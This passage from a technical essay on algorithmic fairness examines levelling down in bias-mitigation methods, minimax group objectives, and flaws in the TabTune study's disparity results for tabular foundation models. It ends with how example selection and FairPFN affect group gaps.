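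The table shows how several methods changed the results, in rounded percentage points, compared with ordinary training in the same set-up (own calculations from their figures). FairMixup used a smaller network and larger images than the other methods.

| Method | True-positive rate, better-served group | True-positive rate, other group | True-positive-rate gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
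| Penalty on the gap | −17.8 | −9.0 | −8.8 | −2.3 |
| FairMixup | −33.0 | −28.7 | −4.4 | −5.1 |
| Synthetic images to balance the data | −3.5 | −0.1 | −3.4 | −0.3 |
| Reweighting | −4.9 | +2.7 | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| Domain-independent training | +3.3 | +9.0 | −5.6 | −0.6 |
| Adversary | −12.7 | −16.4 | +3.7 | −1.4 |

The penalty is the clearest case. It reduced the gap in true-positive rates from 12.5 points to 3.8, but the rates themselves fell from 73.9% to 56.1% in one group and from 61.3% to 52.3% in the other, so the model missed more smiles and eyeglasses in both. Mixing in "no" answers to reach the same gap would have lowered the rates further, to about 22% and 18% (own calculation). The penalty also widened the accuracy gap from 4.3 points to 6.6, because accuracy fell by 2.3 points in the group where it was already lower and barely changed in the other.

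Not every method levelled down. Reweighting raised the lower true-positive rate, although about two thirds of the reduction in the gap came from a fall in the better-served group's rate. Domain-independent training, which learns a separate output for each group, raised both true-positive rates. Accuracy still fell in both groups, which suggests that the model was giving more positive answers, including wrong ones. The claim that existing methods made every group worse off therefore holds better for accuracy than for true-positive rates.

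Zietlow and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing a model's error into three parts. Noise comes from inconsistent labels, bias from the model's inability to fit the data, and variance from the sample it was trained on. CelebA has one label per picture for each attribute, so they treat the noise as zero. A large network fits its training pictures almost perfectly, so the bias is also near zero. The gap on new pictures then comes almost entirely from a difference in variance, meaning that the model generalizes better to one group than to the other. But the model classifies nearly all the training pictures correctly in both groups, so a penalty computed on those pictures has almost no gap to reduce and may do little except disrupt learning. The same could happen when a bank fine-tunes a large pretrained network on a small table.

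More varied data should help if the problem is generalization. Zietlow and colleagues generated new pictures by blending existing ones inside an image generator, and used held-out data to direct them to the group with the lowest accuracy. This raised worst-group accuracy from 90.1% to 90.4%, but it lowered the worst-group true-positive rate from 61.3% to 59.8% and widened the gap. The result was more convincing in a separate test on 32 attributes, with four groups defined by sex and true label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the true-positive-rate gap fell from 22.0 points to 12.3, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

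In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) later found a different pattern in tabular data. They applied eight bias-mitigation methods to 32 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute and model, with 20 runs each. The privileged group's true-positive rate fell significantly in 50.8% of cases, while the other group's rose in 55.5% and fell in only 4.3%. They call this zero-sum, but the size of the losses relative to the gains varied a great deal. On average, adjusting predictions for equalized odds lowered the privileged group's rate by 4.3 points and raised the other group's by 2.5. Fair-SMOTE, which balances the training data with synthetic rows, lowered the privileged group's rate by 3.5 points and raised the other group's by 8.1.

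The privileged group's loss was not always necessary, either. When Chen, Li and colleagues applied the best method only to the unprivileged group, that group kept its gains, the privileged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied it to both groups. The overall selection rate rose by only 0.01 on average. But a bank using this approach would have to consider each applicant's group when deciding, which the law may forbid.

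The difference between images and tables is consistent with the variance explanation, since most models in the tabular study were too simple to fit their training data perfectly. But the two studies also used different methods and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. Weak baselines are another complication. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that most fairness methods don't significantly outperform well-tuned ordinary training.

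### The argument over levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down is wrong in nearly every use of machine learning. They imagine a screening system that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk. This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and eventually further changes would reduce accuracy too much. The only way left to close the remaining gap is to reclassify some white patients as low risk. More white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient benefits.

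In their view, this follows from how developers choose models. A parity condition requires two rates to match but can be met at any level, so developers pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Reversing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some, so the most accurate way to reach parity is to raise one group's rate and lower the other's.

Levelling down closes the bank's true-positive-rate gap and lowers accuracy by only about two points (own calculations from its confusion tables, as are the figures below). To raise the younger group's rate to 90% instead, the bank would have to lend to half of the younger applicants it had rejected. Four more people who repay would get loans, along with 27 who default, and accuracy would fall by about 11 points. Using scores to choose among the rejected applicants would reduce the loss, but Mittelstadt and colleagues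 concede that levelling up usually lowers accuracy more for the same degree of equality.

Besides the wasted accuracy, they object that taking a benefit from one group instead of extending it to another can express contempt for the people who were left out. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them to everyone, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. This argument applies less easily to classifiers, because the insult in Jackson came from a decision that everyone could see and understand. A developer who accepts a toolkit's default expresses no such contempt, although the undiagnosed patient is just as badly off.

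A strict egalitarian replies that equality is good in itself, so a levelled-down outcome is better in one respect even if it benefits nobody. The usual objection is that an outcome can't be better in any respect if it is better for no one. That denies the egalitarian's premise, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who holds it. The constant classifier provides a stronger objection. If only equality matters, a screening system that misses every cancer is as good as one that finds them all, and better than one that finds 95% in one group and 94% in the other. Few egalitarians accept this, and most hold that welfare matters too. They then have to decide how many missed cancers a smaller gap is worth, which requires knowing each group's rates as well as the difference.

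Another reply, which Mittelstadt and colleagues take more seriously, is that levelling down can help people indirectly by removing an entrenched advantage that blocks their opportunities. American colleges have long given prestigious men's sports far more money than women's sports, and most couldn't afford to fund every team at that level, so some cuts may be fair. The argument works when people compete for something scarce, but detecting one patient's cancer takes nothing from another patient. Loans are a mixed case because a bank with limited capital might have to refuse some older applicants to lend to younger ones. But then the younger applicants gain directly, so the refusals are redistribution rather than levelling down.

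Levelling down can also serve as protest. While the legality of same-sex marriage was in dispute, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone, to help same-sex couples gain the right to marry sooner. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly make a model worse for the advantaged group, so that a company can't profit from it until it works for everyone. But the Oregon measure was public, temporary and clear in its purpose, and a model that quietly misses more cancers is none of these. Developers could put the same pressure on the company by withholding the model.

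Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group, such as finding at least 85% of cancers in each. Lowering the better-served group's rate does not help meet this minimum. On the Adult dataset, they raised women's selection rate as far as ordinary parity methods do, but without lowering men's. They showed most of these results on training data, so the loss in performance on new data is uncertain. A minimum selection rate also assumes that selection is a benefit. And a classifier that says "yes" to everyone meets any minimum selection rate or true-positive rate, so the proposal also needs a separate accuracy requirement.

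### Worst-group accuracy and minimax objectives

Instead of closing a gap, developers can try to make the worst-served group's results as good as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, look for the model h that solves

minimize over h: max(error of group 1, …, error of group K)

A minimax model, which minimizes the highest group error, never leaves any group with a higher error than a model of the same class that equalizes error across groups. Suppose the best equal-error model has an error of 0.20 in every group. That model is also a candidate in the minimax search, so no group's error under the minimax model can exceed 0.20.

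In each round, their algorithm trains a model on weighted data, measures each group's error, and multiplies the group's weight by exp(η × error), where η sets the step size. Groups with high errors therefore count for more in the next round. The final classifier picks at random among the models from all rounds. On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and sex, the worst group's error was about 0.325 and the best group's 0.295. An algorithm that equalized errors, using the same type of classifier, left every group between 0.38 and 0.39. Enforcing equality can therefore harm even the group it is supposed to help, although these errors were measured on the training data.

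The guarantee depends on finding the best model in each round. This can be done for linear regression, but not efficiently for classification errors, so there the algorithm is a heuristic. Small groups also make measurement difficult. Diana and colleagues show that the size of the smallest group limits how well the results carry over to new data. With 100 people in each of the bank's groups, an accuracy of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.04 (own calculation), so the bank can't be confident which group is served worse.

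The other groups' errors also don't affect the objective as long as they stay below the maximum. Minimizing it therefore favors a model with 19% error in both groups over one with 5% error in one group and 20% in the other, even though this raises the first group's error by 14 points and lowers the second's by only one. Diana and colleagues propose a relaxed version that caps every group's error at a chosen level and minimizes overall error within that limit. With a cap of 20%, the bank could keep the model with errors of 5% and 20%.

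Finally, the constant classifier can still do well. If fewer than 1% of people in each group have a cancer, a classifier that always predicts "no cancer" has a worst-group accuracy above 99%. The problem is worse with false-positive or true-positive rates, because always predicting "no" gives every group a false-positive rate of zero, and always predicting "yes" gives every group a true-positive rate of one. On COMPAS, the relaxed algorithm could reduce the worst group's false-positive rate from about 0.37 to zero, but only by predicting that nobody would reoffend, which gave an overall error of 0.44.

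One way to exclude both constant answers is to average the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate (one minus the false-positive rate) within each group. Any constant classifier then scores 0.50 in every group. The bank's model scores 0.80 for older applicants and 0.85 for younger ones, and random mixing moves both scores towards 0.50 (own calculations).

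## One experiment across all the adaptation methods

In the study that introduced TabTune, Tanna and colleagues applied in-context learning, meta-learning, full fine-tuning and LoRA to the same pretrained tabular models. They reported both accuracy and three measures of disparity, so readers can compare their results with the mixing baseline. They concluded that the results confirm a "fundamental accuracy–equity trade-off", but almost all the evidence for this comes from models that had stopped working.

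### Models, datasets and training settings

The disparity results cover seven model families: TabPFN, TabICL, TabDPT, ContextTab, Mitra, OrionMSP and OrionBiX. ContextTab also uses the wording of column names and categories, and Mitra's pretraining combined several kinds of synthetic data. Four of the five people who wrote the TabTune paper also built the Orion models, so they have a stake in the comparison, although they report the Orion models' failures as plainly as the others'.

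OrionMSP and OrionBiX both extend TabICL. *Multi-Scale Sparse Attention for Tabular In-Context Learning* (Bouadi, Seth and colleagues, 2025) introduces OrionMSP, which relates columns to one another individually and in groups of 4 and 16. *Bi-Axial Attention for Tabular In-Context Learning* (Bouadi, Seth and colleagues, 2025) introduces OrionBiX, which combines columns differently from TabICL and is pretrained on explicit episodes. Because the three models share much of their design, a failure common to all of them is weaker evidence than three independent failures would be.

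The experiment tests every model with in-context learning. It also tests all except ContextTab and the newest TabPFN after meta-learning and after supervised fine-tuning, and five of those after LoRA versions of both. The paper gives no separate settings for the disparity runs, so they presumably use TabTune's defaults, which vary a good deal between models. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the weights.

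| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, OrionMSP, OrionBiX | 5 epochs, 16 rows per batch, learning rate 0.00001 | 5 epochs, 48 support and 32 query rows, learning rate 0.000002 |
| TabDPT | 5 epochs, 32 rows per batch, learning rate 0.00002 | 5 epochs, 512 support and 256 query rows, learning rate 0.00001 |
| Mitra | 5 epochs, 128 rows per batch, learning rate 0.00001 | 3 epochs, 128 support and 128 query rows, learning rate 0.00001 |
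| TabPFN | 25 epochs, up to the whole table at once with 30% of it as queries, learning rate 0.00001 | 3 epochs, batches of 256, learning rate 0.00001 |

The paper's main text names Adult, the German credit data and COMPAS as the datasets for measuring disparity, but an appendix lists nine. The other six cover credit card defaults in Taiwan, Portuguese school results, law school admissions, employees leaving IBM, mortgage applications in New York and an American health survey. The datasets range from 649 to nearly 49,000 rows. Every number in the results is an average over datasets.

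### A smaller gap from a model that no longer works

The table gives the most telling results, rounded to three decimals.

| Model | Adaptation | Selection-rate gap | True-positive-rate gap | Equalized-odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | In-context learning | 0.290 | 0.328 | 0.317 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | Meta-learning | 0.314 | 0.333 | 0.310 | 0.868 |
| TabICL | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.055 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.458 |
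| TabICL | Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.157 | 0.409 | 0.404 | 0.488 |
| OrionBiX | In-context learning | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.270 | 0.878 |
| OrionBiX | Meta-learning | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.162 | 0.874 |
| OrionBiX | Meta-learning with LoRA | 0.315 | 0.288 | 0.272 | 0.875 |
| OrionBiX | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.182 | 0.176 | 0.618 |
| Mitra | In-context learning | 0.019 | 0.098 | 0.059 | 0.690 |
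| Mitra | Meta-learning | 0.259 | 0.330 | 0.275 | 0.797 |
| Mitra | Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.003 | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.713 |

Adaptation hardly improved accuracy on these datasets. Apart from Mitra, which started with very low accuracy, no model gained more than 0.3 percentage points. OrionBiX achieved the highest accuracy in the study, 0.878, with its weights unchanged.

Supervised fine-tuning cut TabICL's selection-rate gap from 0.290 to 0.055. Tanna and colleagues describe this as "striking fairness gains", while noting the large loss of accuracy, to 0.458. Replacing a random 81% of the original model's predictions with a fixed answer would have narrowed the gap as much and kept accuracy much higher. If the fixed answer is right 70% to 73% of the time, accuracy would be between 0.73 and 0.76 (own calculations).

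The range of 70% to 73% is an estimate, because the paper doesn't report how common each label is. It is based on the accuracy of Mitra, which seems to have predicted the same label for nearly everyone. For the three datasets named in the text, the shares of the more common label given earlier average 66.6%, and with that figure mixing would reach an accuracy of 0.71. The conclusion would hold at much lower values. Fine-tuned TabICL would only match the baseline if a constant answer were right 36% of the time on average. The average over all nine tasks can't be that low, because seven of them have just two classes, so the more common label covers at least half the cases in each of those seven (own calculations).

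Mixing would also have shrunk the other two gaps by 81%, to about 0.06 each. Fine-tuning made both slightly larger. The two results can coexist because errors in opposite directions cancel in the selection rate. Suppose that half of each group is truly positive, and that a model has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 30% in one group, and rates of 30% and 60% in the other. It selects 45% of each group, so a bank that tracked only its lending rates would find no gap, even though the model is right for 65% of the people in the first group and 35% in the second (own calculation).

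The Orion models also fell below the baseline. Supervised fine-tuning reduced OrionMSP's selection-rate gap from 0.338 to 0.123 and its accuracy from 0.875 to 0.475. Mixing would have achieved the same gap reductions while keeping both Orion models' accuracy at 0.76 to 0.78, under the same assumption about the constant answer (own calculation).

Across the study's 30 combinations of model and method, accuracy and disparity rise together mostly because of these failures. Nineteen combinations have an accuracy above 0.85 and selection-rate gaps between 0.20 and 0.34. Within this group, accuracy and the gap are only weakly correlated (0.31). Another nine have an accuracy below 0.75 and gaps of at most 0.16 (own calculations). Six of these nine are TabICL and Orion runs, and predicting the same class for everyone would have been more accurate than any of the six, with no gap.

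A real trade-off between accuracy and disparity may still exist on these datasets, since base rates differ between groups in at least some of them, such as Adult. Measuring it would require varying the decision threshold for each group in a working model and tracing the resulting frontier, which the TabTune study didn't do.

### Mitra and the constant answer

Mitra has the smallest selection-rate gaps in the study, and Tanna and colleagues describe it as the best on fairness but low in accuracy. Its weighted F1 score helps explain why. The F1 score of a class combines precision and true-positive rate, and the weighted version averages the scores of all classes according to how common they are. For a constant answer that is right with frequency m, the class it names has a precision of m and a true-positive rate of 1, and the other class scores zero. The weighted F1 is therefore

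m × 2m/(1 + m) = 2m²/(1 + m)

After supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, Mitra had an accuracy of 0.713. With m = 0.713, the formula gives an F1 of 0.594, and the reported F1 is 0.603. With its weights unchanged, Mitra had an F1 of 0.585, against 0.564 from the formula (own calculations). The match isn't exact, partly because the figures are averages over datasets, but it is consistent with a model that almost always gives the same answer. TabDPT had an accuracy of 0.860 and an F1 of 0.851 after the same LoRA fine-tuning, so a working model shows no such drop from accuracy to F1.

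Meta-learning then raised Mitra's accuracy considerably, to 0.797, and its selection-rate gap from 0.019 to 0.259. With LoRA, accuracy was 0.810 and the gap was 0.260. Mitra's gap was small only until it began to distinguish between cases. The paper's text describes Mitra after meta-learning as "highly fair", but its own table contradicts this.

Mitra's low accuracy is probably due to a fault in the set-up rather than the model. On the study's 155 datasets from the TALENT benchmark, Mitra scored 0.394 with its weights unchanged, while TabPFN scored 0.851. Yet Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* lists Mitra as surpassing both the second version of TabPFN and TabICL. TabTune's default configuration for Mitra specifies only two layers, each 64 numbers wide. TabTune may have built a small new network without loading the pretrained weights, but this is a guess. Either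 way, Mitra's results are weak evidence of how adaptation affects a working pretrained classifier.

### OrionBiX after meta-learning

One result looks like a real improvement. After meta-learning, OrionBiX's selection-rate gap fell from 0.333 to 0.202 and its true-positive-rate gap from 0.286 to 0.201, while its accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Reaching the same selection-rate gap by mixing would have lowered accuracy to about 0.81 or 0.82 (own calculation), more than five points below OrionBiX's accuracy.

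OrionBiX may have kept its accuracy under meta-learning because of how it was pretrained. Bouadi and colleagues argue that TabICL's pretraining treats each synthetic table as a single task, whereas OrionBiX learned from many small episodes, so meta-learning continues the kind of training it has already had. This is consistent with results on TabZilla, another benchmark, where meta-learning lowered TabICL's accuracy from 0.873 to 0.696 but left OrionBiX's at 0.873. The difference in pretraining doesn't explain why OrionBiX's disparity fell, because nothing in the episodes rewards equal treatment of groups.

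Almost none of the improvement remained when the same training used LoRA, which left the selection-rate gap at 0.315 and the true-positive-rate gap slightly higher than before. LoRA limits how much the weights can change, so a smaller effect would be unsurprising, but this is the closest thing to a replication in the study. No other model showed a comparable fall. With full meta-learning, the selection-rate gap fell by 0.034 for both OrionMSP and TabDPT and rose by 0.024 for TabICL.

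The average also doesn't show which datasets the fall came from. If it covers all nine, an average fall of 0.131 means a total fall of 1.18. A gap can fall by at most 1, so it must have fallen on at least two datasets, and possibly only two (own calculation). The paper doesn't report each group's rates, so readers can't tell whether the worse-served group gained or the other lost.

### Why fine-tuning may break an in-context model

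Tanna and colleagues attribute the collapse of TabICL and OrionBiX to overfitting and the loss of pretrained behaviour. They suggest that full fine-tuning fits every weight to one narrow dataset and erases what the model learned from many others, especially when the dataset is small, and that meta-learning avoids this because its episodes resemble the way people use the model. They didn't test this interpretation. They don't compare accuracy on training and test rows, which would reveal overfitting, or measure how far the model's internal representations moved.

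Tanna and colleagues' own results fit parts of this account poorly. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, yet supervised fine-tuning with LoRA also brought TabICL down to 0.488 and OrionBiX to 0.640. The added matrices can still override pretrained behaviour, but a collapse evidently doesn't require updating every weight. The paper's claim that LoRA mitigates the collapse is true only in a limited sense, because LoRA worked well with meta-learning, where these models hadn't collapsed anyway.

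Overfitting should also do the most damage on small datasets. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from in-context learning to supervised fine-tuning on the study's general benchmarks (own calculations from the reported averages).

| Model | Fine-tuning | Under 1,000 rows | 1,000 to 10,000 rows | Over 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | Full | −15.6 | −9.3 | −21.0 |
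| TabICL | LoRA | −3.4 | −20.6 | −27.1 |
| OrionBiX | Full | −11.7 | −6.3 | −20.2 |
| OrionBiX | LoRA | −7.5 | −17.6 | −23.9 |
| OrionMSP | Full | −1.0 | −4.6 | −16.0 |
| OrionMSP | LoRA | +0.7 | −13.0 | −19.0 |

In every row of the table, the loss is largest on the largest datasets. This seems to conflict with the paper's advice that fine-tuning is most useful above 10,000 rows of data. The datasets in the three columns differ in more than size, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the pattern suggests that something other than a shortage of data causes the loss.

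The way the training batches are built is a plausible cause. TabTune uses half of each batch as context for models such as TabICL, so a batch of 16 rows trains the model to predict 8 rows from 8 others. In use, the model receives the bank's whole table, perhaps thousands of rows. Fine-tuning on such short contexts may therefore weaken its ability to use long ones. Eight rows are also often uninformative. In Adult, where about a quarter of people have the positive label, one batch in ten would have no positive example in its context (own calculation).

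This would also explain why larger tables fare worse. Five epochs take about 300 updates on the German credit data and about 15,000 on Adult if every row is used for training (own calculation). More updates would move the model further from its pretrained behaviour, and a larger table also increases the difference between training and use.

Results for the models whose accuracy didn't collapse under supervised fine-tuning give this explanation mixed support. TabPFN kept its accuracy, and it trains on up to the whole table at once, with 70% of it as context. TabDPT also kept most of its accuracy, at 0.853, although its batches contain only 32 rows. If TabTune split each batch in half as well, 16 rows of context were enough to avoid a collapse, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did.

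Meta-learning on TabICL uses 48 support rows instead of 8, but it also uses one fifth the learning rate and draws its rows differently, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune TabICL with batches of 16, 128 and 1,024 rows while holding the learning rate and number of updates fixed. If accuracy recovered with the larger batches, the short contexts would be the likely cause. Until someone runs such a test, the collapse is evidence about TabTune's default settings, not supervised fine-tuning in general.

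### Repeated figures and missing details

Several rows in the study match more closely than separate experiments should. TabPFN's accuracy, F1 and all three disparity measures are identical to four decimals after meta-learning and after supervised fine-tuning. On the general benchmarks, the two methods gave different accuracies, such as 0.852 and 0.846 on TALENT. The two matching rows may come from a single run, although Tanna and colleagues cite TabPFN's steady results as a sign of robustness. Other studies of fine-tuned TabPFN are therefore a better guide.

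TabICL likewise had identical selection-rate gaps, true-positive-rate gaps and accuracies after meta-learning with and without LoRA. For OrionMSP, all three disparity measures match. The study's calibration results are also the same with and without LoRA for all five models on all three benchmarks. Copying errors would explain these matches, as would TabTune failing to apply LoRA when requested. For the calibration figures, copying seems more likely, because accuracies on those benchmarks differ by up to 23 points between runs with and without LoRA.

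The paper also gives no standard deviations or confidence intervals for disparity, and it doesn't mention repeated training runs. This is a concern for small datasets. If a fifth of the 649 Portuguese students formed the test set, a selection-rate gap between two equal groups would have a standard error of up to 0.09 (own calculation). Averaging over nine datasets reduces the noise, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between models mean little.

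Other omissions also limit the averages. Two of the nine tasks have more than two classes, and the paper doesn't explain which prediction counts as positive there. It lists several sensitive attributes for every dataset without specifying which ones the averages use. It gives no formula for equalized odds, so those figures are comparable only with one another. ContextTab's selection-rate gap of 0.208 is close to that of OrionBiX after meta-learning, but ContextTab needed so much memory that the researchers tested it only on smaller subsets of the benchmarks. If that restriction also applied here, its average isn't comparable with the others. The disparity results also leave out decision-tree ensembles, the traditional approach, so they can't show whether pretrained models treat groups more equally than those ensembles do.

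A later version of the TabTune paper added TabPFN-2.5, which had a selection-rate gap of 0.307 and an accuracy of 0.876 with its weights unchanged. The other disparity figures stayed the same. In January 2026, four of the five authors published a follow-up, *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (Tanna, Seth and colleagues, 2026). They state that they measured disparity on nine datasets, which settles whether there were three or nine. The follow-up omits ContextTab and TabPFN-2.5, but its other disparity results match the earlier ones to the last decimal, so it isn't a replication.

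The follow-up describes the training differently. Supervised fine-tuning now has up to ten epochs, learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005, and early stopping, which normally ends training when accuracy on held-out rows stops improving. Retraining with these settings would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so at least one of the two descriptions is probably wrong for these runs. Early stopping would also make the collapse harder to explain, because training should end almost at once if a model gets steadily worse on held-out rows. The follow-up advises caution with supervised fine-tuning and recommends meta-learning as the default, but it still presents the disparity results as a "clear accuracy–equity trade-off". Neither paper covers *TabICLv2*, the 2026 successor to the model that lost the most accuracy.

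## Prediction with the weights unchanged

In the TabTune study, TabICL and OrionBiX had selection-rate gaps of about 0.3 before any training on the new tasks. Such a gap can come from pretraining, from the labelled examples supplied with each query, from the decision threshold and, for language models, from the wording of the prompt. A bank that leaves the weights unchanged can still adjust all of these except the pretraining.

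### Where the disparity comes from

TabPFN learned from synthetic tables with no real people in them, so its pretraining data can't have recorded past discrimination. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) tested whether this makes its predictions fairer by comparing it with three simpler models on 500 rows of Adult. It then repeated the test with a biased sample of the same size, drawn after removing 70% of a group of women who worked long hours. With the biased sample, TabPFN's selection-rate gap, averaged over race and sex, rose from 0.16 to 0.23, and its accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.81. The simpler models' gaps rose by 0.04 to 0.09, so synthetic pretraining gave no special protection. On two of the other three datasets, biased sampling slightly narrowed TabPFN's gap, so whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on who is missing from the sample.

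Liu and colleagues also state that with 500 rows of Adult, TabPFN's gap was significantly lower than those of the simpler models. Their figures for the unbiased samples don't support this, because TabPFN's gap was 0.16 and the simpler models' gaps were between 0.12 and 0.16.

Pretraining on real tables doesn't seem to make predictions less fair. Kenfack and colleagues expected that TabDPT, which was pretrained on real data, might reproduce more real-world bias than TabPFN and TabICL. It was often as fair as they were or fairer, and no model was consistently the fairest.

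The labelled examples have a clearer effect. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) tests three small language models on rows from Adult and COMPAS written as text, with zero, four or eight labelled examples. The test sets contained equal numbers of people from each combination of race and outcome, so guessing would be right half the time and a perfect model would have no racial gap. Without examples, accuracy was close to chance and the racial gaps were therefore negligible. Adding examples raised accuracy and introduced gaps.

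Changing the examples can also have the same effect as changing the threshold. Suppose the bank drops half of the defaulters from its examples and keeps everyone who repaid. A model that takes the base rate from those examples will double its estimate of each applicant's odds of repayment. An applicant with a one-in-three chance of repaying then gets a score of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 now admits the same people as a threshold of one third did before (own calculation).

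A language model's prompt contains more than the data. The prompt for Adult in *Prompt Fairness* (2025) describes the dataset, adds general socioeconomic assumptions and instructs the model to treat gender and race as inaccessible. Changing any of these parts could change the gap between groups.

### Three ways to change the examples

Kenfack and colleagues tested three ways to reduce disparity by changing the data a tabular model receives. The table shows TabPFN's accuracy in percent, followed by its selection-rate gap in percentage points, for five of their eight tasks. The sensitive attribute is age for credit risk and gender for the others.

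| Task | Unaltered | Correlation removed | Groups balanced | Uncertain rows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 80.8 / 14.2 | 81.4 / 26.8 | 81.0 / 14.1 | 80.1 / 8.9 |
| Attractiveness, from facial attributes | 80.6 / 14.5 | 80.5 / 13.2 | 80.5 / 15.1 | 79.9 / 10.0 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 70.5 / 9.8 | 70.4 / 9.8 | 70.9 / 10.1 | 70.0 / 8.3 |
| Credit risk | 74.8 / 5.1 | 75.3 / 11.8 | 74.4 / 5.9 | 74.0 / 4.7 |
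| Public health insurance | 84.7 / 1.8 | 84.6 / 1.6 | 84.5 / 1.8 | 81.6 / 2.1 |

Balancing the groups means discarding random members of the larger group until both are equally common among the examples. This made little difference to the gaps, and Kenfack and colleagues conclude that under-representation alone doesn't explain them. Balancing also leaves the base rate within each group unchanged, so if men in the examples earn more than women, they still do afterwards.

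Correlation removal changes the features instead. For each feature z, the method fits a straight line that predicts z from the sensitive attribute s, and subtracts the predicted part:

z* = z − w(s − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average of s, and w is the slope of the line. With two groups, w is the difference between their averages, so the step gives both groups the same average for every feature. The method then drops the sensitive attribute.

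On the income task, this correction nearly doubled the selection-rate gap and raised the true-positive-rate gap from 5.5 to 27.4 points, because it depends on each person's group and leaves a trace of that group in the data. Suppose half the people in a table are men, and men work 5.4 hours a week more than women on average. The method subtracts 2.7 from every man's hours and adds 2.7 to every woman's, so 40 hours becomes 37.3 for a man and 42.7 for a woman. The averages now match and the linear correlation is zero, but if people reported whole hours, every man's figure ends in .3 and every woman's in .7 (own example). A transformer can use this pattern to tell men from women, although a linear model can't.

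Kenfack and colleagues used TabPFN to predict gender from the features of the income data, and correcting those features raised its accuracy from 77% to 100%. TabPFN also predicted group membership perfectly from the corrected features of the other seven datasets, but the selection-rate gap grew markedly on only four of the eight. Leaked group information evidently does harm only where it also helps to predict the label.

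The remedy is to correct only the labelled examples and leave new applicants' features unchanged. On the income task, this lowered TabPFN's accuracy at predicting gender to 54% and made the gap smaller than with unaltered data. It also means the bank doesn't need to know a new applicant's group.

### Selecting examples by conformal prediction

The most successful of the three methods keeps only examples whose sensitive attribute is hard to predict. The reasoning is that a model can't easily learn to rely on gender from people whose gender is hard to predict. Kenfack and colleagues identify these examples with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the true label.

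They set aside 20% of the data and train a classifier on half of it to estimate p, the probability that a person belongs to group 1. On the other half, they measure the error |s − p| for each person, where s is the person's true group, 0 or 1. They then find the threshold τ that a share 1 − ε of these errors don't exceed. With ε = 0.05, 95% of the errors are at most τ. For each candidate example, the prediction set contains every group whose error would be within τ:

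prediction set = {s : |s − p| ≤ τ}

The example stays only if both groups are in the set, which happens when

1 − τ ≤ p ≤ τ

If τ is 0.9, examples with p between 0.1 and 0.9 stay. If τ is 0.6, only those between 0.4 and 0.6 do.

The parameter ε controls how many examples remain. The paper states that a smaller ε removes more examples and makes predictions fairer, but in its equations a smaller ε raises τ and widens the band, so more examples stay (own derivation). The code may define ε differently from the text, so anyone using the method should count the remaining examples at each setting.

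With ε = 0.05, the selection-rate gap on the income task fell by 37% while accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Randomly mixing in a constant answer could match this only if that answer were right 79% of the time, almost as often as the model (own calculation). On Adult, the gap fell from 17.0 points to 5.5, while accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%. Mixing would have caused about twice that loss in accuracy for the same reduction in the gap (own calculation).

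Selecting examples by uncertainty helped less where the gap was already small. On the health insurance task, accuracy fell by three points and both the selection-rate gap and the true-positive-rate gap grew. TabPFN could predict gender with 91% accuracy, so few examples were uncertain enough to keep. Kenfack and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to having fewer examples. In a separate test with between 100 and 5,000 examples, selection by uncertainty produced the smallest gaps at every size, so its advantage doesn't come only from using less data. But applicants whose group is easy to predict have few similar people among the selected examples, and their predictions may suffer most. The method also requires a classifier for the sensitive attribute, which Kenfack and colleagues note could be unlawful in some countries.

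Their equalized-odds formula adds the true-positive-rate and false-positive-rate gaps, but in several rows the reported figure equals the true-positive-rate gap exactly, down to the standard deviation. The figures are probably the larger of the two gaps, as Fairlearn computes by default. If so, the bank's example model would score 0.20 on their measure, not 0.30.

### FairPFN

Another approach is to build fairness into the pretraining, so that the bank only has to indicate which column is sensitive. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) does this for a causal definition of fairness, under which a person's prediction should stay the same if they had belonged to the other group and everything that follows from membership had also changed.

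Real data doesn't include the labels that would have occurred without the influence of a sensitive attribute, so Robertson and colleagues use synthetic data. They generate each training table from a random causal network in which a binary sensitive attribute influences some features and the label. They then cut the attribute's outgoing links and recompute the labels. The model receives the biased table as examples and learns to predict the recomputed labels. It was trained on about 1.5 million such networks, which took three days on one graphics card.

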